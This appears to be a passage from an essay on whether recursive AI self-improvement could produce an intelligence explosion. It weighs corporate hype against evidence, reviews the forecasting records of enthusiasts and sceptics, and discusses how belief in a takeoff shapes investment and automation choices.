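On 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If it includes only a model and its copies, they all share the same training. Salvaggio compares this closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise. He argues that improvement needs varied inputs, and that copies working on automatically graded tasks tend to converge.

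Anthropic's documents suggest a much wider boundary for the "self". The company had about 5,300 employees in September and had raised $141 billion by the end of June. According to its investor presentation, quoted in Willison (2026), Claude trains and runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, each of which needs its own software. If the "self" includes all this, then it is a company with its staff, investors and suppliers that improves.

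Self-improvement in this wide sense is weak recursion, which has been routine in AI for years. A company can benefit from letting readers take evidence of weak recursion as a sign that AI is about to improve itself without people.

Salvaggio's question is therefore useful for judging what companies claim. It doesn't show that progress will be slow, because the growth equation applies to any system that improves itself, including one made of people, money and chips. In its assessment, METR found that this wider system had sped up.

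### How much the source of a belief matters

A forecast can be right even if it began in science fiction and makes its believers rich. Space travel, for example, was a theme of science fiction long before governments paid for rockets. To show that a takeoff will not happen, a critic has to dispute one of its premises, and recounting the history of the idea does not do that.

The source of testimony affects how much weight it deserves. Suppose a reader gives a takeoff a 20% chance and thinks a company selling shares would announce progress towards one with 90% probability if it were coming and 60% if it were not. The announcement should then raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. If the company were equally likely to make the announcement in either case, the estimate should stay at 20%. It would be a mistake to lower it, as people do when they treat hype as evidence that a technology doesn't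 work.

### The forecasting record

People who expected fast progress have predicted AI capabilities well. In the best-known test, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the participating experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in 2025.

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about how likely an AI was to win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff, put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a fairly small update. Both thought gold was more likely to come after 2025.

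The other main piece of evidence is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Williams cites a later scoring in its favour. The scenario described a boom in chatbots and rising investment in large models more than a year before ChatGPT. Its social forecasts were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into rival ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described.

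People may remember only the forecasts that did well. If a hundred people had written such scenarios, each with a 5% chance of doing well by luck, about five would now seem prescient. But few people published anything so detailed in 2021, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Enthusiasts have also made bad forecasts, including Good's about the twentieth century and Hinton's about radiologists. Williams criticises sceptics who confidently predicted that deep learning was about to "hit a wall". More cautious sceptics have made better forecasts about employment, elections and the ability of agents to run research by themselves.

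Each camp has therefore been strongest on its own subject. The enthusiasts' record is a good reason to take their new capability forecasts seriously, including the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a forecaster could have predicted every result so far by extending trends in computing power and spending, without assuming that AI would run its own development.

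### Whether belief can bring about a takeoff

Robert Merton, the sociologist who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used the example of a bank that fails because its depositors wrongly believe it is failing. Belief alone cannot fulfill a forecast of superintelligence in this way, because the technology also has to work.

An earlier AI race shows that a forecast can drive investment without coming true. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. The forecast alarmed other governments, and Britain and the United States felt they had to respond with large programmes of their own. The reasoning machines did not arrive, and funding for AI fell sharply at the end of the decade.

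Today's forecasts can speed up AI research in a similar way, by attracting money for chips. A one-off rise in spending raises the pace of progress but not the returns exponent, so it cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion. A feedback loop in which revenue pays for more chips might do so, and investors who believe in a takeoff can finance that expansion before the revenue exists, though they can also stop. Saini and Wang report that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

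Belief in superintelligence may matter more because it influences what companies choose to automate. A company that expects recursive self-improvement will train its models to do AI research before it trains them to do nursing administration. This raises the share of research labour that AI supplies, which raises the loop gain. If ρ, the returns to research labour in software, is above 1, full automation takes the gain past the threshold for runaway growth. If ρ is 0.7, the gain never exceeds 0.7, however much money and effort the forecast attracts.

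Forecasts of a takeoff can also help prevent one if they lead governments to enforce a slowdown. In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies joined a call to slow the technology down, and such calls are persuasive because people fear runaway self-improvement. The same companies have so far kept releasing stronger models, so expectations have probably hastened the attempt at full automation more than they have delayed it. Expectations cannot determine whether ρ is above or below 1.
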